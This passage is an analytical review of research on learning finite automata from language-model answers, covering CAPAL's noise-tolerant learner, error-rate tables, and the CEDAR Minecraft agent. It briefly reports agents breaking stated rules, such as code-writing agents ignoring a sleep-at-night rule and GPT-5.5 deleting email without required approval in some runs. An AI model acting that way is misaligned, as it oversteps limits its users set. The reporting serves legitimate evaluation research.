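The 2024 paper trained a second learner on all the stored answers and counterexamples whenever they conflicted, then relabeled the stored answers to match the automaton this learner found. The 2026 paper replaced this method with CAPAL, an algorithm designed not to rely on any single answer.

### Comparing histories by many continuations

L∗ puts two histories in different states as soon as their rows differ in one cell. CAPAL instead measures the fraction of continuations on which the rows differ, and separates the histories only if that fraction is larger than errors alone would produce.

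Suppose the model mislabels each sequence with probability η, independently of the others. For two histories in the same state, the recorded labels differ only if exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability

p₀ = 2η(1 − η).

This is the noise floor. At an error rate of 5% it is 9.5%, and at 15.6% it is 26%. The learner adds a tolerance for chance variation,

τ = √( ln(2/α) / 2m ),

where m is the number of continuations and α is the accepted risk of separating two histories that belong together. It also sets an upper limit on τ. If the recorded labels differ on a fraction of at most p₀ + τ, the histories count as the same state.

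CAPAL builds the rest of the L∗ loop around this test.

1. Ask a few dozen questions to estimate η, and compute the noise floor.
2. Group the stored histories with the same-state test. Each group becomes a state.
3. Extend each history by each event. If the result fits no group, store it as a new history and regroup.
4. Check that histories in the same group still belong together after the same event. If they don't, add a continuation that separates them and regroup.
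5. Build the automaton and submit it as an equivalence query.
6. Use the counterexample, if there is one, to correct the stored answers, then regroup.

In step 4, the learner gets the continuation from a discrimination tree. The tree's leaves are the groups, and each branching point holds a continuation that separates the groups on one side from those on the other. Suppose two histories fall into different groups after the event "drying". The learner finds the point where the paths to those two groups split and puts "drying" in front of the continuation stored there. The resulting continuation should separate the original histories. A task with n states needs at most n − 1 separating continuations, so the learner asks few extra questions and receives few extra wrong answers.

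In step 6, the counterexample's label permanently replaces the stored answer for that sequence and determines whether the state the sequence reaches is accepting. The learner then uses Rivest and Schapire's method to extract a new continuation from the counterexample. If the method finds none, only the label was wrong, and the learner leaves the table as it is unless the same counterexample appears again.

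Chen and colleagues trace a run on a two-state task, which accepts sequences with an even number of a's, at an error rate of 10%. The empty history and (a) belong in different states, and their true labels differ on every continuation. Because of wrong answers, their recorded labels differ on only three of eight continuations (0.375), but this is just above the threshold of 0.3, so CAPAL separates them. The empty history and (b) belong in the same state. Their recorded labels differ on two of eight continuations (0.25), which is below the threshold, so CAPAL treats them as one state. The first automaton has the right transitions but accepts in both states, because the language model wrongly accepted (a). The teacher returns (a) as a counterexample, CAPAL corrects the label, and the second automaton is right.

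### What the theorem needs

Chen and colleagues prove that CAPAL finds exactly the right automaton with high probability. For a fixed error rate and confidence level, it needs as many questions as L∗, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that the equivalence oracle is perfect, that the average error rate is below one half, and that the learner's estimate of this rate isn't too low. It also bounds chance variation with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires errors on different sequences to be independent.

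Part of the guarantee does not depend on the language model, because a perfect equivalence oracle never approves a wrong automaton. A learner that ignored the model and submitted every possible automaton in order of size would have the same guarantee. CAPAL's contribution is to find a correct automaton with far fewer equivalence queries.

The number of continuations that CAPAL needs depends on how different the states are. If the true labels of two histories differ on a fraction d of the continuations, the recorded labels differ on an expected fraction of

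p₀ + (1 − 2η)² · d.

In the robot's task, only one of the 21 continuations of up to two events, (drying, recharge), distinguishes "wet" from "failed", so d is just 1/21. At an error rate of 5%, the expected recorded difference is 13.4%, and the noise floor is 9.5%. Even a tolerance of 10 percentage points would put the threshold at 19.5%, so CAPAL would usually merge the two states. Longer continuations help only a little, because d never exceeds 5/64 for continuations of any fixed length. Even at that d, with α at 0.05, it takes about 460 continuations for the tolerance to fall below the gap between the expected difference and the noise floor.

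The theorem covers this by letting m grow as the gap shrinks, but a small experiment may not include that many questions. A counterexample can add (drying, recharge) to the continuations, but it then counts as one vote among many. CAPAL is therefore better suited to tasks such as counting a's, where the states differ on most continuations, than to tasks where a rare sequence of events determines recovery or failure.

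The assumption that the model's errors are independent is even stronger. Suppose the model overlooks the rule about drying off and accepts every sequence that contains a recharge and no lava. If water no longer matters after recharging, the model mislabels only 5 of the 64 sequences of three events (7.8%), but all five errors concern the same rule. The empty history and (water) get the same label after every continuation, so the same-state test finds no differences and merges them.

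If the teacher then returns (water, recharge) as a counterexample, the corrected label makes the two histories differ on only one of 21 continuations. That is 4.8%, well below the noise floor for a 5% error rate, so the test treats the one correct answer as noise. The learner would need several more counterexamples about the same rule to separate the states. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) found a similar weakness in L∗ itself. In its experiments, which replaced equivalence queries with random tests, L∗ coped well with random noise but poorly with structured noise.

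### Better questions and better learning

Chen and colleagues compared five ways of getting answers from the model.

- **Direct:** the model answers "true" or "false" immediately.
- **Reasoning:** it reasons step by step before answering.
- **Verification:** a second call checks whether the reasoning fits the rule and the sequence. If the reasoning is sound but the answer contradicts it, the program reverses the answer.
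- **Contrast:** the prompt also includes two similar sequences whose labels are known, chosen with a discrimination tree.
- **Code:** the model writes a program that labels sequences, and the program answers all the questions.

The contrast prompt reduces the risk that examples chosen by similarity will mislead the model. Suppose the rule is that a sequence must start with a, and the model is asked whether abbbbb follows it. The most similar known sequence may be bbbbbb, which differs in one symbol and is negative, so a model given only this example might answer "no". The tree adds a similar sequence from a neighbouring state, such as a, which is positive. With both examples, the model is more likely to base its answer on the first symbol.

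The first results table gives the error rates and the average number of calls to the model for each automaton.

| Answers | Error rate | Calls, LearnAnyway | Calls, CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15.6% | 46.1 | 43.8 |
| Reasoning | 6.8% | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| Verification | 4.4% | 51.6 | 29.0 |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 51.8 | 29.1 |
| Code | 1.3% | 1 | 1 |

The first four error rates already appear in the 2024 paper, and each is based on between 1,040 and 1,390 answers. Those are enough answers to show that reasoning helps, but not that verification works better than contrast.

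The second table gives the fraction of automata that each learner recovered exactly. TTT is a later algorithm related to L∗ that uses fewer queries. With perfect answers, all four learners recovered every automaton.

| Answers | L∗ | TTT | LearnAnyway | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.071 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.250 |
| Reasoning | 0.393 | 0.429 | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| Verification | 0.429 | 0.464 | 0.714 | 0.679 |
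| Contrast | 0.536 | 0.571 | 0.714 | 0.821 |
| Code | 0.678 | 0.750 | 0.786 | 0.928 |

This table almost certainly covers only 28 of the 200 automata in the set named by the 2026 paper, which have 2 to 50 states and come from a textbook and two collections of regular expressions. With 200 automata, every fraction in the table would be a multiple of 0.005, but only 0.250, 0.500 and 0.750 are. All twenty fractions match a whole number out of 28 (two of them rounded down). The 2024 paper used 28 textbook exercises and printed the same L∗ and TTT figures for the first four kinds of answer.

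The best result, 0.928, means 26 of 28 automata were recovered, and a 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate is about 77% to 99%. CAPAL recovered three more automata than LearnAnyway with the contrast prompt, four more with code, and one fewer with verification. The paper nevertheless describes CAPAL as consistently as good or better.

Better answers account for most of the rise from 7 automata to 26. They raised plain L∗ from 2 to 19, while switching from L∗ to CAPAL added five automata with direct answers and seven with code. The number of automata recovered also depends on more than the average error rate. The contrast prompt led to about as many errors as verification, but every learner except LearnAnyway recovered more automata with it, perhaps because it reduced errors on the questions that distinguish between states.

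CAPAL seems to recover from errors, not just avoid them. With the contrast prompt, it asked roughly 29 questions per automaton. If each answer independently had a 4.7% chance of being wrong, all 29 would be right only about a quarter of the time, yet CAPAL correctly learned 82% of the automata. The errors may have been concentrated in a few hard automata, though, which would make this weaker evidence of recovery.

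With direct answers, CAPAL failed on three quarters of the automata, even though the model's error rate was well below one half and the equivalence oracle was perfect. By the theorem, CAPAL should succeed on nearly all the automata if it asks enough questions, so either the runs ended too early or the model's errors weren't independent.

### Without a perfect examiner

In these experiments, a program that already knew the correct automaton answered the equivalence queries. This is reasonable for testing a learner, but someone who had such a program wouldn't need to learn the automaton. Its counterexamples also give the learner a lot of information. When Chen and colleagues injected random errors at rates up to 20%, CAPAL needed fewer questions than LearnAnyway. But above about 18%, a learner that used only the counterexamples and asked no membership queries could do better than either. A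 language model that answers directly has an error rate of 15.6%, which is close to the point where its answers stop being useful to a learner with perfect counterexamples.

Chen and colleagues also tested CAPAL with an equivalence oracle that sometimes misses errors. When the proposed automaton was wrong, the oracle failed to return a counterexample with a probability of up to 10%, and the run then ended with a wrong automaton. With membership errors at 0% or 5%, CAPAL still found the right automaton in roughly 80 to 95% of runs. This is about what one would expect, since at a 10% miss rate, a run that proposes two wrong automata has an 81% chance of receiving counterexamples to both.

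Asking the equivalence query four times, and accepting the automaton only if no call returned a counterexample, brought accuracy close to 100%. This lowers the risk of approving a given wrong automaton from one in ten to one in 10,000 and hardly changes the number of membership queries.

But repetition works here only because the four misses are independent, and persistent errors are not. A simulator that never puts water near a charger won't produce the counterexample (water, recharge) however many times it is run. A person who hasn't thought about that case may approve the same wrong automaton every time. The test also didn't include false counterexamples, which would be worse for CAPAL than missed ones because it gives counterexamples priority over all the model's answers.

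Random testing runs into the same difficulty, because somebody still has to label the sequences correctly. "Recharge and avoid lava" gives the wrong label to 5 of the 64 sequences of three events, so 37 random sequences would have a 95% chance of including at least one of these. But if the labels come from the model that overlooked the rule about drying off, they will always agree with the wrong automaton. In practice the check has to come from outside the model, such as from executing the automaton in the environment, as *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) does in Minecraft.

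### Letting the model write a program

The code method had the lowest error rate and needed one call per automaton. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also tried having the model write programs for the robot's task, but report that these never helped learn an adequate automaton. They say the model judged the current sequence superficially and then focused on describing everything it understood as a program.

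The two programs they print, both written by GPT-4o, suggest a simpler explanation. The prompts give only two rules, to recharge and to avoid lava. They omit the rule about drying off, although the nine labelled examples include (water, recharge) as negative and (water, drying, recharge) as positive.

The first program merges repeated tiles, answers "no" if the sequence contains lava or lacks a recharge, and otherwise looks the sequence up in the list of examples. If the sequence isn't listed, it answers "unsure". Although the description is incomplete, the program never gives a wrong answer. But it leaves open every new sequence that might succeed, so the learner can't use it to find out what happens after water.

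The second program could answer only "yes" or "no". It ignores the examples and accepts every sequence with a recharge and no lava, so it accepts (water, recharge) even though the prompt lists that sequence as negative. L∗LM's cache would correct this answer but not the one for (drying, water, recharge), which the program also accepts. The program behaves exactly like the teacher that overlooked the drying rule, with an error rate of 7.8% on sequences of three events. The reasoning prompt's error rate isn't much lower, at 6.8%, but all of the program's errors support the same wrong automaton.

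Both programs carry out the two stated rules correctly, so a lack of reasoning about those rules can't have caused the failure. The incomplete description explains the failure better. The descriptions of the 28 textbook automata were complete, such as "words that end with (a, b)", and a programmer could turn each into a few lines of code. The paper on L∗LM reports no separate result for programs written from all three of the robot's rules, which would test this explanation directly.

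The two experiments differ in more than the completeness of their descriptions. L∗ recovered all 28 automata with perfect answers, but only 19 with answers from code. Unless it stopped for some other reason, at least nine of the programs must have given a wrong answer during learning, even though the descriptions were complete. One mistake about an edge case, such as the empty sequence, can be enough to cause a failure. CAPAL corrected most of the resulting errors because it received genuine counterexamples. In the robot experiment, the only corrections came from labels that DISS had guessed from two demonstrations.

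A program also has to settle every ambiguity in the description, and it does so without any indication to the user. For instance, it might apply the drying rule literally and accept (drying, water, recharge). Asking the model about one sequence at a time at least gives it a chance to detect that the rule doesn't fit the case. Running code that a model has written from a user's text is also a security risk, which is one reason Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues preferred constrained answers. They recommend running such programs in a sandbox.

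### Writing the automaton directly

A model that can write a program to sort sequences might as well write the automaton itself. *Beyond Memorization* (Shelat, Raval and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models produced a correct automaton for 84 to 90% of 90 problems from textbooks and university courses, but for only 21 to 59% of 180 new problems when asked directly. All three could build an automaton for sequences whose third-to-last symbol is *a*, but none could when the *a* had to be fourth-to-last and *bb* could not appear before any *a*.

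Shelat and colleagues conclude that the models mostly remember familiar solutions. But the new problems are also harder, and about 40% of them fall into the hardest class, with at least 13 states or at least five interacting constraints. Two thirds of them are long regular expressions derived from random automata, not descriptions a person would write. An ordinary program converts such expressions into automata without error, so a model with access to one wouldn't have to do the conversion itself.

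Ordinary descriptions of simple languages gave much better results. In *NILE*, Kneisel, Schmellenkamp and colleagues (2026) collected students' descriptions of formal languages and asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to translate them into formal notation. For six regular languages, it translated 90% of 1,296 descriptions into a correct regular expression. It translated 97% correctly into NILE, a notation they designed to follow the structure of English sentences, in which "contains exactly three a's" and "contains three a's in a row" are both short expressions. The notation was new to the model, which learned it from 62 examples in the prompt. A program can convert either notation into a DFA.

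The error rates for single sequences come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer, stronger models have appeared since. *CEDAR* uses GPT-5.5 to answer membership queries but doesn't report how often its answers are wrong. Current models probably make far fewer mistakes when applying a clearly stated rule to a short sequence. But they can't recover a rule that the user left out, and their errors will persist if they consistently interpret an ambiguous rule differently from what the user meant.

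The NILE figures don't include this second kind of error, because Kneisel and colleagues counted a translation as correct if it matched any plausible reading of the description. By that standard, "dry off before recharging" would have several correct translations, including an automaton that lets a recharged robot drive into water and one that doesn't.

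## Learned automata as rules for an agent in Minecraft

Running an automaton can reveal some mistakes that asking a language model more questions can't, because the agent visibly fails. CEDAR, which Chen and colleagues presented in August 2026, includes this check. It learns automata from English instructions and uses them to control a character in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools.

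It learns two kinds of automata. A skill automaton accepts the sequences of events that achieve a goal, such as mining a diamond. A rule automaton accepts the sequences that satisfy a lasting restriction, such as sleeping at night.

### Choosing an alphabet from 1,429 symbols

CEDAR's full inventory contains 16 actions (such as "mine" and "craft"), 1,404 objects, and nine kinds of observation (such as the time of day or the biome, the type of landscape around the character). Each symbol has a description in words and code that carries out the action or reads the state of the game. An action and an object together make one event, such as "mine diamond ore".

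Learning over all of these would take far too many questions. The actions and objects alone form 22,464 pairs, most of them meaningless. An automaton needs a transition for every event in every state, so one with four states would need about 90,000 transitions.

CEDAR therefore picks a small alphabet for each task before learning. It turns the instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, retrieves the symbols whose descriptions have similar representations, and asks a language model to remove the irrelevant ones. The model can't add a symbol that isn't implemented in code.

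### A run in the game as an equivalence query

CEDAR learns automata with CAPAL, and GPT-5.5 answers the membership queries. Chen and colleagues' proof for CAPAL assumes a perfect equivalence oracle. CEDAR doesn't have one, so it runs the proposed automaton in the game instead.

1. The program finds the shortest path from the automaton's current state to an accepting state, and the character tries to produce the events on that path.
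2. If an event doesn't happen, the program temporarily disables that transition and looks for another path.
3. If no path is left, the recorded sequence becomes a negative counterexample.
4. If the automaton accepts but the character hasn't achieved the goal, the recorded sequence is also a counterexample.
5. If the run succeeds and produces no counterexample, learning stops.

Testing the automaton in the game works well for prerequisites, because the game enforces them. For example, a player can't get a diamond from ore without at least an iron pickaxe. If the automaton accepts "mine diamond ore" by itself, the character tries the shortcut, fails, and returns the sequence as a counterexample.

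The test is much weaker for restrictions that the environment doesn't enforce. Suppose CEDAR were learning the robot's task and had reached "recharge and avoid lava", without the rule about drying off. The shortest accepted sequence is (recharge), so the robot would drive to a charger, probably without touching water. The run would succeed, and learning would stop with the wrong automaton.

The test also rarely reveals that an automaton is too strict. Chen and colleagues write that the environment can return a counterexample when behaviour the automaton rejects turns out to be feasible. But the character only tries paths that lead to acceptance, so it would find such a case only by accident.

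Chen and colleagues also tested CEDAR on five tasks in the household simulator iTHOR, and four worked on the first pass. The fifth, cooking a potato, failed because of the camera's perspective, and adding a "look up" action repaired the automaton. That is a sensible fix for a skill, but looking up is not part of cooking a potato. After this repair from a failed run, the automaton describes both the task and the simulator, so it may not suit a robot with a different camera.

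For rules, a person can supply counterexamples by annotating a recorded run, demonstrating the right behaviour, or writing down a sequence and its label. Human input is necessary because game data can show that it is night, but not that the user wanted the character to be asleep.

### Mining diamonds and sleeping at night

CEDAR combines a skill with a rule by intersecting their automata, so the result accepts a sequence only if both do. In a simplified version of "mine diamonds but sleep at night", the skill automaton has two states, "searching" and "found", and mining a diamond moves it from the first to the second. The rule automaton has three states.

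| State | night falls | sleep | mine diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| free to work (start, accepting) | must sleep | free to work | free to work |
| must sleep | must sleep | free to work | broken |
| broken | broken | broken | broken |

The skill automaton accepts (night falls, mine diamond), but the rule automaton ends in the state "broken", so the intersection rejects it. Both automata accept (night falls, sleep, mine diamond).

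Only five of the six pairs of states are reachable. The pair "searching" and "broken" never occurs, because only mining breaks the rule, and mining also completes the skill. In CEDAR's version, the skill automaton has seven states and the rule automaton has nine. Of the 63 possible pairs, only 17 are reachable.

The program plans in the combined automaton, so it takes the rule into account whenever it chooses an action. If night falls while the character is searching, the pair changes to "searching" and "must sleep", and the shortest path to acceptance then starts with sleeping. The same rule can be combined with any other skill that uses compatible symbols.

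Unlike the game-based planner by Watanabe and colleagues, this planner doesn't account for the environment's worst-case behavior. It can start a long trip just before dusk and replan only once it is dark. The intersection ensures that every accepted sequence obeys the learned rule, but not that the character can always complete one.

It is also hard to tell why the published rule has nine states when a simple reading needs three. More symbols, such as one for placing the bed, could account for some of the extra states. The published diagram leaves out the rejecting states and some transitions, so a reader can't check whether the remaining extra states express something the user wanted.

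### Five runs per condition

Chen and colleagues compared CEDAR with two agents that write code. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first, an agent of the same name for Minecraft. It prompts a language model for a program, runs it, and sends the model any errors and a report of the results. If another call to the model confirms that the program worked, Voyager saves it in a library of skills. The second, CodeAct, from *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024), acts by writing Python programs, which it can revise over several turns.

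The researchers told each code-writing agent to craft a diamond pickaxe, keep collecting diamonds, and sleep at night in a bed it already had. They tested each agent with and without an added assertion that it sleeps at night. If the assertion failed, the agent could repair its behaviour. Each condition had five runs, and finding one diamond counted as completing the task.

| Method | Found a diamond | Kept the rule | Both in one run | Mean health |
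|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 4/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 4.0 |
| Voyager with assertion | 4/5 | 2/5 | 0/5 | 8.4 |
| CodeAct | 3/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 | 4.8 |
| CodeAct with assertion | 0/5 | 3/5 | 0/5 | 12.0 |
| CEDAR | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 18.4 |

The row for Voyager with the assertion can't be right. If Voyager found a diamond in four of five runs and kept the rule in two, at least one run must have done both. Chen and colleagues define joint success as doing both, so the joint success entry should be 1/5 or 2/5. Either one of the three counts is wrong, or joint success required something more than the paper states.

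The strength of the evidence depends on how many times Voyager succeeded. If the two methods were equally likely to succeed and had five successes between them in ten runs, all five would be CEDAR's only once in 252 times. With one success for Voyager, a result this favourable to CEDAR would occur about once in 42 times, and with two, about once in 12.

Five runs also give little evidence of how reliable CEDAR is. The 95% confidence interval for a result of 5/5 is 48% to 100%, so an agent that breaks the rule or misses the diamond in a third of its runs could still have produced it. For 0/5, the interval is 0% to 52%. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as descriptive.

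Their explanation for the gap is plausible. The assertion runs only when a program returns control to the agent, so a program that starts digging in the afternoon can continue through the night. The agents also tended to plan sleep as a single step, which they could complete once and then ignore. CEDAR tracks the rule from one action to the next.

But an agent can check a rule before every action without learning an automaton. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), a language model translates an English rule into temporal logic and an expert checks the formula. A program then turns the formula into an automaton, blocks any action that would break the rule, and sends the agent an explanation. CEDAR's comparison doesn't include a condition with this kind of checker. Adding one would separate the benefit of constant checking from any benefit of CEDAR's way of learning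 the rule.

The baselines may also not represent what current agents can do. Chen and colleagues don't clearly state which language model they ran Voyager and CodeAct with. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 103 office-style scenarios. In one, for example, the agent had to get approval before deleting any email. GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 12.4% of runs when the rule appeared only in a message many turns earlier, compared with 1.0% when the current request repeated it.

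These tasks are quite different from digging through a Minecraft night, so the percentages don't apply there, but they do suggest that current agents don't typically break a rule in nearly every run. Shen and colleagues also reduced GPT-5.5's violations to zero, without learning an automaton, by putting the relevant rule back into the prompt and checking each action before it took effect.

### Where the sleep rule came from

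Chen and colleagues state that they used no human counterexamples in the comparisons with code-writing agents, but in an appendix they list the human counterexamples behind their three rules.

| Rule | Human counterexamples | States, same table | States, table of combined automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep at night | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Mine minerals only at night | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Stay in the windswept forest | 4 | 2 | 2 |

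One author supplied all 17. The paper assigns them to "specification demonstrations", but those demonstrations contain the same three rules as the comparisons.

There are two ways to reconcile this. The author may have corrected the sleep rule before the researchers ran the finished automaton without further help, or the researchers may have learned a second automaton for the comparison without human corrections. The matching count of nine states suggests the first, but two separately learned automata for exactly the same rule would also have the same size. The different counts for night mining show that the paper describes at least two versions of that rule.

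If the first explanation is right, the comparison shows that an agent with an expert-corrected automaton kept a rule that code-writing agents mostly broke, but not that CEDAR can get the rule from the instruction alone. In that case, the conditions with assertions are the fairer comparison, because experts wrote those assertions. If the second explanation is right, the result would be more impressive, because the nine-state rule would have come almost entirely from GPT-5.5's answers. The paper would then need to report that automaton and how its training went without author involvement.

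Eight corrections are few enough that a user might be willing to give them. But an author who knows how the learner works is likely to choose more useful examples than a typical user. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, with only one person giving feedback, they can't measure how much the result depends on that person.

The evaluation has a related weakness. A run counted as keeping the rule if it didn't violate the assertions experts had written. "Sleep at night" could mean going to bed as soon as it gets dark or at some point before morning, and it may or may not allow the character to finish a tunnel first. If the same people corrected the automaton and wrote the assertions, a score of 5/5 shows only that CEDAR followed their reading of the rule.

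### Night mining, one forest, and crafting

The second instruction was to collect as many different items as possible but dig for minerals only at night. Over five runs, each lasting one full Minecraft day (24,000 game ticks), CEDAR collected an average of 57.4 different items and Voyager 24.8. CEDAR also took more actions than Voyager, 137 compared with 106, because it explored by day and mined by night.

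These figures don't show whether either agent kept the rule. The text refers to a table for the share of mining done outside the night, but the table contains only actions and collected objects. A separate graph shows when the agents mined but doesn't give the share, so a reader can't tell how often each one broke the rule.

The third instruction was to explore but stay in the windswept forest. Its automaton needs only two states, one for having stayed inside so far and one for having left. The evidence is a pair of maps combining five runs, in which CEDAR's activity stays in the forest while Voyager's spreads over several biomes.

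For both exploration tasks, the paper gives no size for a skill automaton, and the combined automaton has the same number of states as the rule. So the paper reports a real intersection of two automata only for the diamond task. This may be because "as many as possible" has no natural form as an automaton, which accepts or rejects a sequence without ranking those it accepts.

The crafting experiments are larger, with 25 runs for each method and task. Chen and colleagues used no human counterexamples in learning these skills. The table compares the versions that have a skill library. An iteration is one round of prompting the language model, and the averages include only successful runs.

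| Task | Voyager, successes | CEDAR, successes | Voyager, iterations | CEDAR, iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pickaxe | 25 | 25 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 25 | 25 | 16.2 | 9.6 |
| Diamond pickaxe | 17 | 23 | 28.9 | 19.8 |
| Lava bucket | 25 | 25 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| Compass | 25 | 25 | 17.7 | 10.0 |

The success rates differ only for the diamond pickaxe, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The savings in prompting are clearer, and they come from reusing automata. To learn a skill with the same action as a stored skill but a different object, CEDAR replaces the object in the stored automaton and refines the result. For example, "mine iron ore" can serve as a template for "mine coal ore".

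Without the library, CEDAR needed about as many iterations as Voyager, or more. It succeeded more often with the diamond pickaxe (18 runs against 11) and the lava bucket (25 against 19), but less often with the compass (nine against 17). CEDAR also made more calls to the language model early on the way to a first diamond, using 18 by the time it had wood, compared with four for Voyager. Its total for the diamond was lower, at 37 calls compared with 75.

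The baseline looks reasonable here. In Wang and colleagues' original experiments, Voyager made the lava bucket in an average of 21 iterations and the compass in 18, close to the new figures. It did better on the diamond pickaxe, with 19 iterations and three successes out of three. Three runs are too few to conclude that the new version is worse, since an agent that succeeds 68% of the time would succeed in all three almost a third of the time.

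Chen and colleagues also ran automata that experts wrote by hand. These succeeded in all ten runs on four of the tasks and in nine of ten on the diamond pickaxe, where the starting map caused the one failure. Automata are therefore expressive enough for these skills, and most of CEDAR's failures must come from learning the automata.

### Symbols that never reach the learner

Choosing the alphabet can introduce an error that later questions are unlikely to uncover. Suppose the alphabet for the robot's task contained lava and recharge but left out water and drying. No automaton over these two symbols could contain the rule about drying off. A run in which the robot gets wet and then recharges would be recorded as (recharge). GPT-5.5 would correctly label (recharge) a success, the robot would reach the charger, and the automaton would pass the test.

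CEDAR can add a symbol and start learning again, keeping the labels that are still valid, but only if a run reveals that something is missing. In this case, a run would reveal the omission only if its final check already tested whether the robot was dry. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such omissions can go unnoticed, but they didn't measure how often.

The paper compares the retrieved symbols with those in 44 validated skill automata and reports an accuracy of 0.937, but doesn't define accuracy. If the figure is the chance of retrieving each symbol a task needs, and these chances are independent, retrieval would find all the symbols for a five-symbol task only about 72% of the time.

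Another measure, the overlap coefficient, was 0.921. It is usually the number of symbols that two sets share, divided by the size of the smaller set. The omission in the robot's alphabet wouldn't lower this score. The robot's two symbols, lava and recharge, are both among the four correct ones, so the score is 2/2, or 1. The third measure, a cosine similarity, was much lower, at 0.45. If it compares the same two sets, one is typically about four times as large as the other, but the paper doesn't state which is larger.

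It would be most useful for users to know how often the final alphabet lacked at least one necessary symbol, for rules as well as skills. CEDAR has a good chance of detecting a missing ingredient because the crafting run fails, but a missing "time is night" symbol causes no failure for it to detect.

### Errors that a run doesn't reveal

To measure how well simulation detects mistakes, Chen and colleagues introduced errors into correct skill automata for 16 items and checked whether simulation produced a counterexample. It did so 93.6% of the time on average, but the rate varied by item, from 100% for coal ore, iron ore and grass to only 49.1% for emerald ore.

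The reported figures are consistent with 110 trials per item, in which case the damage to the emerald automaton went undetected in 56 of 110 trials. The other 15 items average 96.5%, so emerald ore is an outlier. The paper doesn't explain why. Emerald ore is rare and occurs only in certain mountain biomes, so the character probably seldom got far enough to test the damaged part.

This test covers skills, where the game shows whether the character has obtained the item, but it doesn't include damaged rules. If someone removed the "broken" state from the sleep automaton, a run could still end with a diamond, and it would take a person or a separate check to detect the missing state.

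Mistakes that appear late in a run are also hard to find. Most of the counterexamples in the simulations had fewer than seven events, and longer ones were less likely to be found. CEDAR's stopping rule makes this worse, because one successful run can end the learning. If an error shows up in one run out of 20, a single run has a 95% chance of missing it, and 59 independent runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

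Researchers who learn automata of software face the same problem. No finite set of tests can rule out every wrong automaton, so they use test sets with a limited guarantee, as Kruger, Junges and Rot explain in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026). For example, a set can be guaranteed to expose every error if the true system has at most two more states than the proposed automaton. Even then, according to *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), finding counterexamples takes most of the time in practice, and users often run only a sample of the tests.

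CEDAR could adopt such test sets for its skills, but this would require many more runs. Every test would also need a reliable label. The game can't provide one for a rule, so someone would have to judge whether each sequence follows the instruction.

That person and the language model may misread the instruction in the same way. If both take "sleep at night" to mean that the character should go to bed once, the learner receives consistent answers and no counterexample. If only the person misunderstands, a wrong counterexample can override a correct answer from GPT-5.5. Chen and colleagues list both cases among CEDAR's failure modes and do not claim that it can withstand them.

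### Exact enforcement of a possibly wrong rule

CEDAR's paper states, "Exact composition cannot correct incorrectly grounded semantics." The intersection provably accepts exactly the sequences that both learned automata accept, but whether those automata capture the user's instruction depends on the alphabet, the model's answers and the counterexamples.

For the robot, an intersection with "never enter lava" would exclude every sequence that contains lava. If the rule automaton allowed lava after recharging, as some of the automata from DISS did, the intersection would enforce that rule just as exactly. The guarantee also covers only what the log records. If the code that detects lava misses a tile, the robot can drive through it while the automaton stays in an accepting state.

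Chen and colleagues state that the learned rules are "not certified safety specifications". They consider the rules insufficient for physical robots or other safety-critical systems unless someone independently validates the rules and the sensors, enforces the rules at run time, and adds a way to fail safely. The paper's title calls automata "verifiable interfaces", and automata do allow a kind of checking that is difficult with free-form programs. A tool can determine whether two automata accept the same sequences, or whether an automaton ever accepts a sequence containing lava. But someone has to write down the property to check, and the experiments don't include this step.

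### What finite automata can't express

Some instructions can't be represented by a finite automaton. Suppose an agent may borrow any number of tools and must return as many as it took. Three returns complete the task if the agent has borrowed three tools, but not if it has borrowed four. Each number of borrowed tools therefore needs its own state, so the automaton would need infinitely many. If the agent can have at most ten tools at once, 12 states are enough, one for each number from zero to ten and one for failure.

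The same applies to instructions that require unlimited memory, such as retracing an arbitrarily long route in reverse. The programs Voyager writes can handle both because they can store counters and lists.

According to Chen and colleagues, automata suffice when every numerical requirement has its own symbol, such as "has three cobblestones", and each subtask ends within a fixed number of events. The second condition alone guarantees that an automaton exists, because any finite set of sequences has one, but the automaton may be large. Combining several rules can also multiply the states. A skill with seven states and three rules with nine states each have up to 5,103 combinations, although many may be unreachable, as they were for the diamond task.

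For tasks outside these limits, the paper suggests richer models, such as automata with counters. It also mentions leaving the skill as a program and using a finite automaton only for the rule. The rule "sleep at night" needs no counting, however complicated the mining program is, so an automaton could still block each action that breaks it.

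## Training an agent to follow whatever automaton it is given

CEDAR turns an automaton into behaviour by planning a path through it and producing the events on that path one at a time. A controller that handles one event at a time can waste effort even when the automaton is right. Suppose a robot must visit an orange square and then a green one, and the map has two orange squares. The controller heads for the nearer orange square, even if that takes it away from the green one. Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used this example to argue for an automaton-conditioned policy, a neural network that takes the whole DFA and the agent's observation as input and chooses the next action. In their test, it learned to pick the orange square that made the whole trip shortest.

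Training such a policy is slow but only has to happen once. Afterwards, a user can give it any DFA over the same alphabet. Yalcinkaya and colleagues point out that the DFA could be inferred from a few demonstrations and a description, so these policies are a natural next step for the methods described so far.

### The task changes as the agent acts

The policy learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting to the resulting rewards. Each training episode starts with a randomly drawn DFA, and each step goes as follows.

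1. The policy receives the observation and an encoding of the current DFA, and picks an action.
2. The environment changes, and a labelling function reports which event occurred.
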